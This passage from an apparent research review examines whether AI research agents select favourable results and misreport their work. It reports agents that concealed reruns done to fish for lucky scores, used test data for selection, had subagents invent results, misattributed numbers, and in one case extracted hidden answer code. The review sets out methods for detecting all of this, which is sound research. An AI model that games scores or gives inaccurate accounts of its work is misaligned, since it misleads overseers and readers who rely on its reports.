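An agent's description of its own conduct is not reliable. In the immigration study, GPT-6-Luna tried six survey questions and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". It described the comparison in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but in the reruns it was 2.42 times as likely to pick this analysis when the result was favourable.

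### Test scores in the wrong hands

Selection can also be part of a system's design. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to carry out machine learning projects from first idea to finished paper. Both systems are older than the agents in the simulated trials. Luo and colleagues invented a task that the models could not have seen in training, in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

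Machine learning researchers normally train a program on one part of their data, use a second part, the validation data, to choose between versions, and keep a third part as a held-out test. Both systems have a scoring step that picks the most promising version, and in both, this step had access to the test scores.

To find out whether this mattered, Luo and colleagues took five versions from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A scoring step that ignored the test data would have kept choosing the same version.

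| Choice in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best version on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst version on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst version in almost half of the trials, because that version now had the best test score. Both systems used the test data to choose between versions, so the winning test score would be subject to the winner's curse. The experiment does not measure how much this inflates the score.

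The systems' choice of benchmarks was less clearly self-serving. Luo and colleagues offered 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty, under meaningless names, and asked the systems to choose four. Without further information, 18.0% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest level, close to the 20% expected by chance. When it also saw the best known score for each dataset, the share rose to 47.1%. But it made these choices before running any experiment, so it was not reacting to its own results, and a high reference score is harder to beat. The system seems to have preferred datasets where high accuracy looked achievable over datasets with weak baselines, whereas Suwannik instructed the agent to look for results it could improve. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list.

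In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether agents cheated with the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 scored above these levels in five of 20 runs and scored 100% in three of them. In all five, it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset rather than training on the test data, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither.

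Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of metrics. They gave the systems two equally suitable metrics and added noise that lowered the scores on one of them. In the 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric, even in the ten where the noise had made its score the less flattering of the two. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both metrics or replaced them with its own. These choices were arbitrary, but they did not consistently favour the better-looking result.

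### Agents with opinions

Several experiments have given agents expectations, which human researchers also bring to their work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without mentioning a desired result. Each agent then tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report.

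Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to confirm the belief they had received. On the immigration question, the gap between agents given opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views on the same data. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship. The two groups of agents got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as they tried different kinds of analysis, and the final choice among those analyses widened the gap further. So a complete list of an agent's trials would reveal selection at the end, but the agent's choice of which analyses to try may already have slanted the list.

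Newer models may not show this effect. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 22 of 37 agents reported a significant effect in the direction of their belief. No agents did so with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. The Sonnet 4.6 result is relevant here because Suwannik's sessions began with that model. However, Suwannik's agent was told to find an improvement, not to hold a belief about an algorithm.

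In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran four language models nearly 5,000 times on three datasets. Some prompts only described a hypothesis as plausible or implausible, while others asked the agent to find support for it. The strongest request told the agent to search openly for a favourable analysis. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this request than when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. The choice of model also affected the conclusions.

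Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among those that agents with different beliefs get from the same data. Their "m-value" is small if few of those results are as extreme. Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which beliefs someone includes, and that an ordinary result may still have been selected. GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though the reruns had revealed selection.

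### What reviewers can see

Most of the opposing reports in these experiments looked sound to reviewers. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers a summary of each reported analysis without the search that had led to it. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts found none in 31 of the 40 they checked. The pass rates did not differ significantly between the opposing camps. The reviewers were probably right about most of these analyses, since each could be defensible on its own, but they could not judge why the agent had chosen it.

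Luo and colleagues tested how much the records of a search help in detecting flaws. For each of four flaws, including selection on test scores, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the flaw, and asked a language model to detect it. They had inserted some of the rarer flaws by hand. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the traces and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For selection on test scores alone, accuracy rose from 54% to 70%.

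The auditor's accuracy of 74% is still too low to judge a single project reliably. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, only about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct. A stronger model might do better, but no model can find abandoned trials in a paper that omits them.

The auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study could see the full record of each run. It passed 67% of runs overall. It rejected 57% of runs with the strongest request for support and 23% of those with a neutral prompt. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them.

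### Scoring, compliance or dishonesty

An agent may report a favourable result because its scoring step selects for one, because it was asked to, or because it knowingly misreports what it found. These causes need different remedies, and each experiment can detect only some of the causes.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, reversed scores | Test scores | Selection built into the scoring step |
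| Gunsilius and colleagues, reruns | Data | Selection of any origin |
| Bertran and colleagues | Request or stated expectation | Compliance with a request |
| Miao and colleagues | Stated belief | Influence of a belief without a request for a result |
| Balani and Panda | Instruction, with results already fixed | False statements about results |

All the agents in the simulated trials were asked for a compelling finding, so the rates of 54% to 98% do not show how often they would have selected favourable results without that request. Bertran and colleagues provide better evidence that agents comply with such requests, because they changed the request and kept the data the same. Luo and colleagues kept the task the same and reversed only the scores, so compliance cannot explain the change in the agents' choices.

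Balani and Panda tested a language model that had no results to choose between. They gave it finished summaries of four invented studies, varied only the instructions, and had another model judge the 480 reports it wrote. One study showed a real effect, one clearly showed no effect, one had a hidden confounding factor, and one was too small to settle the question. When told to look hard for signs of significance, the model almost never misstated the first three results. All 30 of its reports on the fourth study were wrong, but mostly because they declared too confidently that there was no effect. When told to be brutally critical, the model wrongly dismissed the real effect in 97% of reports. Slanted instructions can therefore distort a report even when there is nothing to select, and the distortion is not always flattering.

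None of these experiments shows that an agent knowingly misreported its results. Showing that would require a record of the agent recognising that a claim is false and then making it anyway, as when an agent reruns a program to get a lucky score and presents it as typical. The undisclosed datasets in Luo and colleagues' study come closest, since the logs contained a choice that the papers left out. But an omission does not prove an intent to mislead, and in one of these cases the logged reason for the choice was faster training or prototyping.

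### From data analysis to algorithms

Agents that improve algorithms can also select favourable results, because they see a result after each attempt and decide what to report. Suwannik's prompt went further than the request for a compelling finding, because it included a search for a beatable target and a stopping rule. An agent that selected results in the eleven experiments would therefore have been following its instructions and need not have been dishonest. The study by Luo and colleagues is the closest in subject, since it concerns machine learning methods and their test scores, but its systems were designed differently from Claude Code.

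The false findings in the simulated trials are weak evidence of how many of the eleven gains are false. Those trials contained no real effects, so every significant result was a mistake, whereas many published programs can be made faster. A program that returns the correct answer in half the time on the same machine also leaves less room for interpretation than a dataset, which can support several defensible analyses with opposite conclusions.

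Gunsilius and colleagues also tested trials in which the programme had a real effect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 points, GPT-6-Luna led in 87 of 99 cases with an outcome that the programme really affected. With an effect of 9.6 points, it did so in 98 of 99. An agent looking for a favourable result will therefore often find a real one if the effect is large enough. But GPT-6-Luna still overstated the evidence. For the smaller effect, the analyses it chose were significant in all 99 original datasets, but only 68% of the time on new data with the same effect.

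## Whether agents' write-ups match the runs behind them

An agent that picks a favourable result because the prompt asked for one may still describe its work honestly. The research group Epoch AI has published a case in which two agents did not describe their work honestly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found.

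Owen and Bye asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The technique had to score higher than a strong existing baseline. The human method used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for 125 days, and had to do everything from proposing ideas to analysing the results.

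Both agents repeated near-identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. According to the transcripts, each agent went ahead although it knew that the repeats would make its results look better than they were. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning the training only to "fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol did not mention its own.

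*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates a score more than picking one run for all datasets. Suppose an agent repeats a run ten times and tests each result on four datasets, with independent noise of 0.5 points on each. The average over the four datasets has noise of 0.25 points, so the run with the best average scores about 1.54 × 0.25 = 0.38 points too high. If the agent instead takes the best of the ten scores on each dataset, each of those scores, and therefore their average, is about 0.77 points too high.

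Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. By a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, apparently by copying older methods it knew. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the part of the method that stayed within the task's rules achieved 15% of that gain. The drop from 35% to 15% is mainly a correction for training time, so it doesn't measure how much the reruns added.

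None of the experiments on selection recorded an agent recognising that a score was inflated and reporting it anyway. InnovationEval comes close to documenting such a case, but Owen and Bye tested only one task and do not establish whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or behaving incoherently.

Two newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, gave misleading accounts of where their scores came from. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO but never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched for the name in its starting code. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, but that change contributed little to the score. Suwannik's table also attributes each of the eleven gains to a source, such as "new algorithm" or "data structure", and an agent can get the source wrong even when the gain is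 real.

### Papers that reported failure

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found much more honest behaviour. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' authors grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 to spend on language models and additional credits for experiments.

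The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents saved. They found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. This surprised them. Most of the collaborators they surveyed beforehand had expected selective reporting. Both agents started with marketable claims and gave them up. In the personality project, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its paper's headline claim. Many of the human-written papers with weak baselines lacked this comparison. In the other project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

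The main agents delegated work to subagents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent caught the problem each time, because it had been told to double-check the subagents' work.

The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on detectors, praised its honesty about limitations but objected to its central conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. A paper can therefore report its runs accurately and still draw a conclusion that they don't support. The agent had also written its own version of a competing detector instead of running the public code, which may have weakened that baseline.

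Kirgis and colleagues also defined reward hacking narrowly, as producing a marketable but unsupported result that deceives a reviewer. A few collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was a similar shortcut, but it falls outside this definition.

### The same model under two sets of incentives

Differences between the models don't fully explain the contrast. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had concealed or played down reruns in InnovationEval. This time Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

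The tasks differed in several ways, and Suwannik's study resembles InnovationEval more closely:

| | InnovationEval | Kirgis and colleagues | Suwannik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Task | Beat a strong baseline | Write a paper that answers an open question | Beat a published algorithm |
| Effect of a lucky score | Brings the agent closer to its goal | Does not answer the question | Ends the search as a success |
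| Use of a negative result | Shows that the agent failed | Can still be the subject of a paper | Shows that the agent failed |

Rerunning a program until its score goes up can help an agent that has a number to beat, but it helps less when the agent is writing for a sceptical reviewer. In the project on detectors, AI reviewers gave about ten "weak reject" verdicts, and the agent narrowed its claims and added caveats in response. The instruction to double-check subagents may have helped too.

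Test results from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, provide some support for the explanation based on scores. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on scored software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR also believes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats.

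However, nobody has given one agent the same project twice and changed only the incentive. Sol's good behaviour was observed in only one run, which also used different software and instructions from InnovationEval. The evidence supports checking agents more carefully when they have a score to beat, but it is not enough to estimate how often they misreport scores.

### Why 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check

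Larger studies report how often mismatches occur, though they define a mismatch more broadly. *Into the Unknown* (2026), by Kim and colleagues, is a benchmark in which agents receive a scientific paper and a direction for further research, and must write the next paper. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas and the conditions a good paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, on subjects such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and only 21 passed a check of research integrity. The most common reasons for failure were claims of work the agent had never done and numbers that contradicted its own records.

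In the integrity check, a language model, GPT-6 Astra, compares each paper with the agent's files on a list of yes-or-no criteria. The check is strict because a paper must satisfy every criterion that counts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who reanalysed the published verdicts, counted 2,376 criteria, or about 18 per paper. If an agent had a 95% chance of satisfying each of 18 criteria independently, only about 40% of its papers would pass. GPT-6 Astra marked 20% of the individual criteria as failed.

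| What the criterion checks | Share of criteria failed |
|---|---|
| The paper describes the code accurately | 52% |
| Numbers trace back to recorded outputs | 38% |
| The paper discloses which conditions stayed fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about which experiments ran are true | 26% |
| Baselines are honest | 8% |
| Results are free of selective reporting | 5% |
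| Results do not come from values written into the code | 1% |

Many failures were errors of detail. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Such errors make a paper unreliable but don't necessarily change its main result.

The low rates for selective reporting and dishonest baselines are weak evidence that these problems are rare. A judge can detect selective reporting only if the files contain the discarded runs, and the auditor in Luo and colleagues' study often missed it even with traces and code. The agents' transcripts revealed the InnovationEval reruns, but the *Into the Unknown* release includes transcripts for only some of the agents.

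The results varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, had 11 of its 15 papers pass, GPT-5.6 Sol had six and Claude Opus 5.5 had four. None of the papers from the other six models passed. One of those models was Claude Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant misrepresentation in its two papers. The two findings are compatible because Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more compelling, while a paper fails this check if it has any of the listed mismatches.

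Human reviewers have also found many mismatches. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote 39 computer science papers each, and two of the researchers compared every paper with the agent's files. Reported results did not match the files in 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% by Kimi Code with K2.5.

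The 31% is the most relevant figure here, because Suwannik also used Claude Code and switched to Opus 4.6 for part of the work. But it is not an estimate of how many of the eleven gains are wrong, because a full paper contains many numbers that could fail to match, and Suwannik's agent wrote a simpler report.

Polished writing can hide these problems. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers 5.45 on average, about the same as a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. AI reviewers with access to the files scored the same papers 0.85 points lower. Zhang and colleagues used different reviewers for the two assessments, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

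### Real numbers in the wrong place

An unsupported number could be invented, or it could be a real result that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by tracing 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. After they removed settings and extraction errors, 211 results remained. The files supported 158 of them. Another 47 appeared there only as the result of something else, such as a different experiment, metric or run, and six did not appear at all.

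Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were somewhere in the agent's files. The sample contained too many easily traceable numbers, and adjusting for this lowers the share to 81%.

Some of these errors would directly distort a claimed gain. In one paper, the agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the file showed that this was the baseline's score. In another, an agent presented the result of a single seed as the average of three. The labels record where each number came from, but not whether the error favoured the agent's claim.

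The researchers conclude that misattribution is more common than invention, but one of their control tests weakens this conclusion. They changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong (0.4583 became 0.4590, for example), and 88% of these values also appeared somewhere in the files. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so an invented result would usually match one of them by chance. At least one of the 47 looks like such a coincidence, because a reported multiplier of 1.57 appeared in the files only as a running time of 1.57 seconds.

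More specific errors, such as a baseline's score reported under the new method's name, are better evidence of misattribution because chance is unlikely to produce many of them. But the four-in-five split treats every match as a misplaced real number, so it is probably too high.

### Tracing a number to its run

Since almost any number appears somewhere in the files, a useful check has to find out whether it belongs to the right result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without a language model:

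1. It extracts each number from the paper along with the surrounding words, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It searches the result files for values that round to the same number. It ignores code, notes and the paper itself, because a number in the agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It compares the words around the number with the labels of each matching value and calculates a score.
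4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number.
5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words that label a value in the files, then

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, general labels that overlap with almost everything. Suppose a number has six words around it, a stored value has five, and they share three. The two sets then contain eight different words, and the score is 3 / √48, or 0.43.

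In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38 that no decoy matched, and certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files. The program did not certify it because the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11. Human annotators had judged the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

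The program compares well with simpler checks at avoiding false approvals, but it misses many sound numbers:

| Check | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judges the best matches | 95% | 36% |
| The tracing program | 49% | 13% |

Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. On papers that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. After adjustment for the sampling, the program certifies only 23% of all reported results. Most of the numbers it doesn't certify are also traceable, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence of an error. Among numbers that played no part in tuning, 51 of the 52 that both the program and the language model accepted were traceable.

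These figures treat the human labels as correct. Two annotators agreed on 45 of 48 numbers, but when the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers, only 15 labels stayed the same.

Tracing also can't detect selection. If an agent repeats a run ten times and reports the highest score under the correct label, the program will find that score in the right file and certify it. The best checkpoints from Fable 5's reruns could have passed this test. A certificate makes an error in the write-up less likely, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from luck or a weak baseline.

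### When the judges disagree

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested how much the integrity verdicts depended on the judge. They had Claude Opus 5.5 assess 30 of the papers with the same criteria and grading code. It passed 12 of them, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Opus passed seven and Astra passed one.

GPT-6 Astra assessed each paper four times, and all four verdicts matched on 90% of the criteria. Opus was at least as consistent on the few papers it assessed more than once. The two judges seem to have applied different standards, and their consistency doesn't show that either standard was right. The figure of 21 passes out of 135 therefore depends partly on the choice of judge.

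The ranking of the companies is more robust. One judge came from OpenAI and the other from Anthropic, but both found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's models, so favouritism by the original judge is unlikely to explain the whole ranking.

The tracing program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in Sol's and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven models. It certified 14% for Opus 5.5, although the original judge had rated that model's integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge has only two or three criteria per paper that concern the source of numbers, so it looks mainly at headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reports those carefully and is less careful with the rest. The headline number matters most to a reader interested in one claimed gain.

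### Mistakes in the agent's own log

Errors can enter the record before the agent starts the final report. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examines the logs of agents that tried to train a small language model faster or improve a hardware design. It compares the agents' assessments of their results with whether each result beat the previous best in the same run.

| Agent's reading of the result | Truly the best so far: faster training | Truly the best so far: hardware design |
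|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |

Most of the results that the agents considered improvements were not new bests. In the training task, the agents' judgments were still somewhat informative, because the results they considered improvements were much more likely than other results to be real ones. Their judgments in the hardware task were of little use. The agents built on 91% of the supposed improvements in the training task and 52% in the hardware task. In some cases, the agents may have meant an improvement over an earlier version rather than over the best one, which would make their judgments look less accurate than they were.

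Suwannik prompted the agent to compare each run with the baseline in a planning document. If the agent misread a comparison there, it could stop too early and repeat the mistake in its summary without intending to mislead.

### How often the records exist

All these checks require records that few readers can get. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews what the developers of 24 automated research systems had disclosed. Most of the systems use language models, but the review includes a few older or more specialised ones for contrast.

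| Disclosure | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Attempts and selection policy | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | 38% |

Code alone would not have revealed the InnovationEval reruns, because the final program is the same whether its score was lucky or typical. Seeds and traces are more useful for detecting reruns, but only nine of the 24 systems came with either. Traces for every attempt at a task are even rarer, as *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* found for experiments on coding agents.

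The 67% for attempts and selection looks better, but a team can state its selection policy without publishing a complete log. If it says it reports the best of five runs but doesn't publish the other four, readers have to trust that there were only five. The figure is also less certain than the one for code, because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about selection than about released files. Ding and colleagues describe such rates as an indication of the general pattern.

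They also propose that developers report how strong their baselines are, but they did not code the 24 systems for this, so their survey does not estimate how often a reader could check for the baseline shortfall. The record of research by humans suggests that this shortfall can be the largest part of a claimed gain.

The run files in Suwannik's study would be more informative than code, since the prompt asked the agent to note after each run what it had changed. A series of runs with hardly any changes would suggest that the agent was waiting for a lucky score. But the agent wrote those notes itself and could have left runs out, just as Sol's write-up in InnovationEval left out the reruns. To check that no runs are missing, a reader would also need the automatic log of the agent's commands and their output.

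## Agent gains measured by tests the agent could not see

A reader can judge a new program without a complete log if someone has compared it with the baseline in a held-out test. *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (Woo, 2026) reports such a comparison for ASE, a widely used open-source library for simulating atoms. The study contains some of the best evidence that agents can improve existing algorithms, and it also shows how much of a gain can come from tuning and selection.

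### Keep or discard

Woo's agents worked in a loop similar to the one in Karpathy's Autoresearch:

1. The agent reads the log and the code history, including attempts it has discarded.
2. It makes one change in the files it may edit and saves the new version before measuring it.
3. It measures the new version on a fixed set of practice problems and runs a series of checks.
4. If the score improves and every check passes, it keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version, but the failed attempt stays in the history.

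The agents were not allowed to edit the checks or the measuring code, and a program looked for such edits after every iteration. Woo later searched the full history of all 83 runs and found no such edits. Unlike Suwannik's agent, these agents did not stop at the first success. In most of the runs that redesigned a method, they had to use all 500 iterations.

Woo chose the held-out problems before the first run and used them only after a run had ended. The problems were stored where the agents could read them, so their secrecy depended on the instructions. Woo audited the strongest runs and found no sign that an agent had looked at the problems.

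### Kernels 22 to 24 times as fast

The agents first had to speed up six kernels, the core routines that do tasks such as calculating forces or finding neighbouring atoms. Each new version had to match the original output to about ten decimal places and pass part of ASE's own test suite. A second agent then looked for an input on which the old and new code disagreed, and had to demonstrate the disagreement by running the code. It caught 51 of at least 53 defective versions that looked like improvements. One was a neighbour search that ran 7.75 times as fast but gave wrong results for some periodic structures.

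In three separate runs, Claude Opus 5 sped up the kernels by average factors of 23.9, 24.1 and 21.8. Individual kernels became 12 to 99 times faster. Woo timed each version repeatedly and shifted the atoms very slightly each time, so a program could not save time by reusing earlier answers. There was no held-out test of speed, but all three final versions passed 480 of 481 relevant tests from ASE's suite. The remaining test is sensitive to rounding, and the original code also fails it with a different seed.

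Slow baselines explain part of these large factors. Woo picked kernels with room for improvement, and four of the six originally looped over atoms one at a time in Python. Some agents also rewrote kernels in C, a much faster language, which raised one run's average from 23.9 to 62.4. Woo used the figures without C as the main result because not every run had used C.

Several of Suwannik's reported gains are also speed-ups from better data structures or leaner code. Woo's results make gains of that size more plausible but don't confirm any particular one.

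### Fewer force evaluations on new problems

For the second job, the agents could change the method itself. Woo chose two common calculations. Structure relaxation moves atoms step by step until the forces on them almost vanish, which gives a stable arrangement. A reaction-path search looks for the easiest route from one arrangement to another. Both evaluate the forces on the atoms repeatedly, and with accurate physical models each evaluation can take minutes or hours, so Woo scored programs by the average number of force evaluations they needed. A failed relaxation counted as 500 evaluations and a failed reaction-path search as 7,009.

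The agents practised on 51 relaxations and 20 reactions. The held-out test used 30 relaxations of other structures and 19 other reactions. Woo had removed five more reactions from the test before the first run because they were practice reactions under different names.

In six of the eight tasks, the agent started from one of ASE's methods and had to stay within that method's family. In the other two, it started from a minimal program and could replace everything. Claude Opus 5 made six runs on each task. On the held-out problems, ASE's methods with default settings needed on average 1.81 times as many force evaluations as the final programs. The factor was 1.63 for relaxation and 2.15 for reaction paths.

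Woo averaged all six runs of each task to get 1.81. Reporting only the best run of each task would have given 2.46. Part of that difference is real, because some of the final programs are better than others and a user could choose the best one. But the next run would usually fall short of 2.46.

Practice scores did not reliably show which program was best. Woo compared the practice and held-out rankings of six runs that started from a minimal program, three by Opus 5 and three by Claude Fable 5.1. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49 for relaxation and 0.14 for reaction paths, where 1 would mean the same order. These figures are imprecise because there were only six runs.

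### How much came from tuning

For each task, Woo also had an agent adjust the starting method's numerical settings, but not its code, for up to 100 iterations. On five of the six tasks that started from ASE's methods, this tuning alone reached 77% to 107% of the final speed-up on held-out problems.

| Starting method | Speed-up from tuning alone | Final speed-up (average of six runs) | Tuning's share of the gain |
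|---|---|---|---|
| BFGS | 1.47 | 1.91 | 60% |
| L-BFGS | 1.47 | 1.69 | 73% |
| BFGS with line search | 1.06 | 1.09 | About two thirds |
| FIRE | 2.09 | 1.96 | 110% |
| CI-NEB with ODE12r | 2.38 | 2.48 | 96% |
| CI-NEB with FIRE | 0.92 | 2.03 | None |

The first four are relaxation methods, and the two versions of CI-NEB search for reaction paths. Woo's percentages divide one speed-up by the other, so BFGS gets 1.47 / 1.91 = 77%. This overstates the importance of tuning, because a speed-up of 1, which is no gain, would still count as 52% of 1.91. The last column uses logarithms so that no gain counts as 0%, and BFGS gets log 1.47 / log 1.91 = 60%. Even on this scale, tuning accounts for most of the gain in all five cases.

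In Woo's figures, the average speed-up falls from 1.81 to about 1.14 when each final program is compared with the tuned version of its baseline. The lower average uses the default version of CI-NEB with FIRE, because tuning made that baseline worse. Most of the original gain therefore came from comparing the programs with baselines that had not been tuned. The estimate is rough, since Woo tuned each method in only one run. The agents also found the tuned settings, but these are not new algorithms.

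CI-NEB with FIRE is the exception. The tuned settings did slightly better on the practice reactions, but they raised the average on the held-out reactions from 2,110 to 2,293 force evaluations. The tuned version failed on four reactions instead of three, and one extra failure can raise the average by as much as 369 evaluations, so it could account for the whole increase. The agents' final programs averaged 1,040 evaluations. This gain must have come from changes to the algorithm, because tuning alone had produced none on the held-out reactions.

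Tuning also failed to help the two minimal programs. The relaxation program got worse, going from 239 evaluations to 268, while the agents' final versions averaged 31. The agents' algorithmic improvement was large, but the starting point was deliberately poor. Tuned L-BFGS needed 34 evaluations, so the agents' programs were only slightly better than a well-tuned standard method.

One of the new components has no published match that Woo could find. Methods like L-BFGS begin each step with a rough guess about how far to move in each direction. The agent combined two such guesses:

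H₀ = w · A + (1 − w) · B

Guess A is based on the bonds between atoms, and B treats all directions alike. At every step the program mixes the two, using the weight w, between 0 and 1, that best fits its five most recent steps. On the held-out problems the program needed 24.5 force evaluations with the mixture, 28.5 with A alone and 34.1 with B alone. The comparison somewhat favours the mixture, because the agent had tuned the program's other settings for the mixture and Woo did not retune them for A or B.

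### From 438 evaluations to 1,109

Every final program had passed the checks on the practice problems, but Woo found faults in five of the path programs on the held-out reactions. A path search produces a chain of intermediate arrangements. The one with the highest energy matters most, because it determines how much energy the reaction needs. Two of the programs loosened the stopping condition only for this arrangement. In some held-out reactions, they stopped while the force on it was still more than three times the limit.

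One of these two programs seemed to need only 438 force evaluations per reaction, which would have made it the best path program that Opus 5 produced without access to earlier runs. When Woo counted the rejected paths as failures, the average rose to 1,109 and the program's speed-up over the standard method fell from about 5.1 to 2.0.

The increase comes from the penalty for failures. An extra 671 evaluations on each of 19 reactions adds up to about 12,700, which is too much for one penalty of 7,009 but is consistent with two. The 1,109 figure therefore shows that the program behind the original figure sometimes failed to finish a path, but it does not estimate how many evaluations the program would have needed to finish those two.

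Each of the other three programs produced one path that was too coarse to use, because about two thirds of the total change happened between two neighbouring arrangements. During the search, Woo's checks had already rejected a more extreme case, a change that halved the number of force evaluations but left 97.6% of one path in a single step.

### Learning from earlier runs

The largest gains came from agents that could read the code, logs and failed attempts of earlier runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each made three such runs on both problems, with 100 iterations per run. Their relaxation programs needed 15.0 to 17.2 force evaluations on the held-out problems, compared with 50.5 for L-BFGS with default settings.

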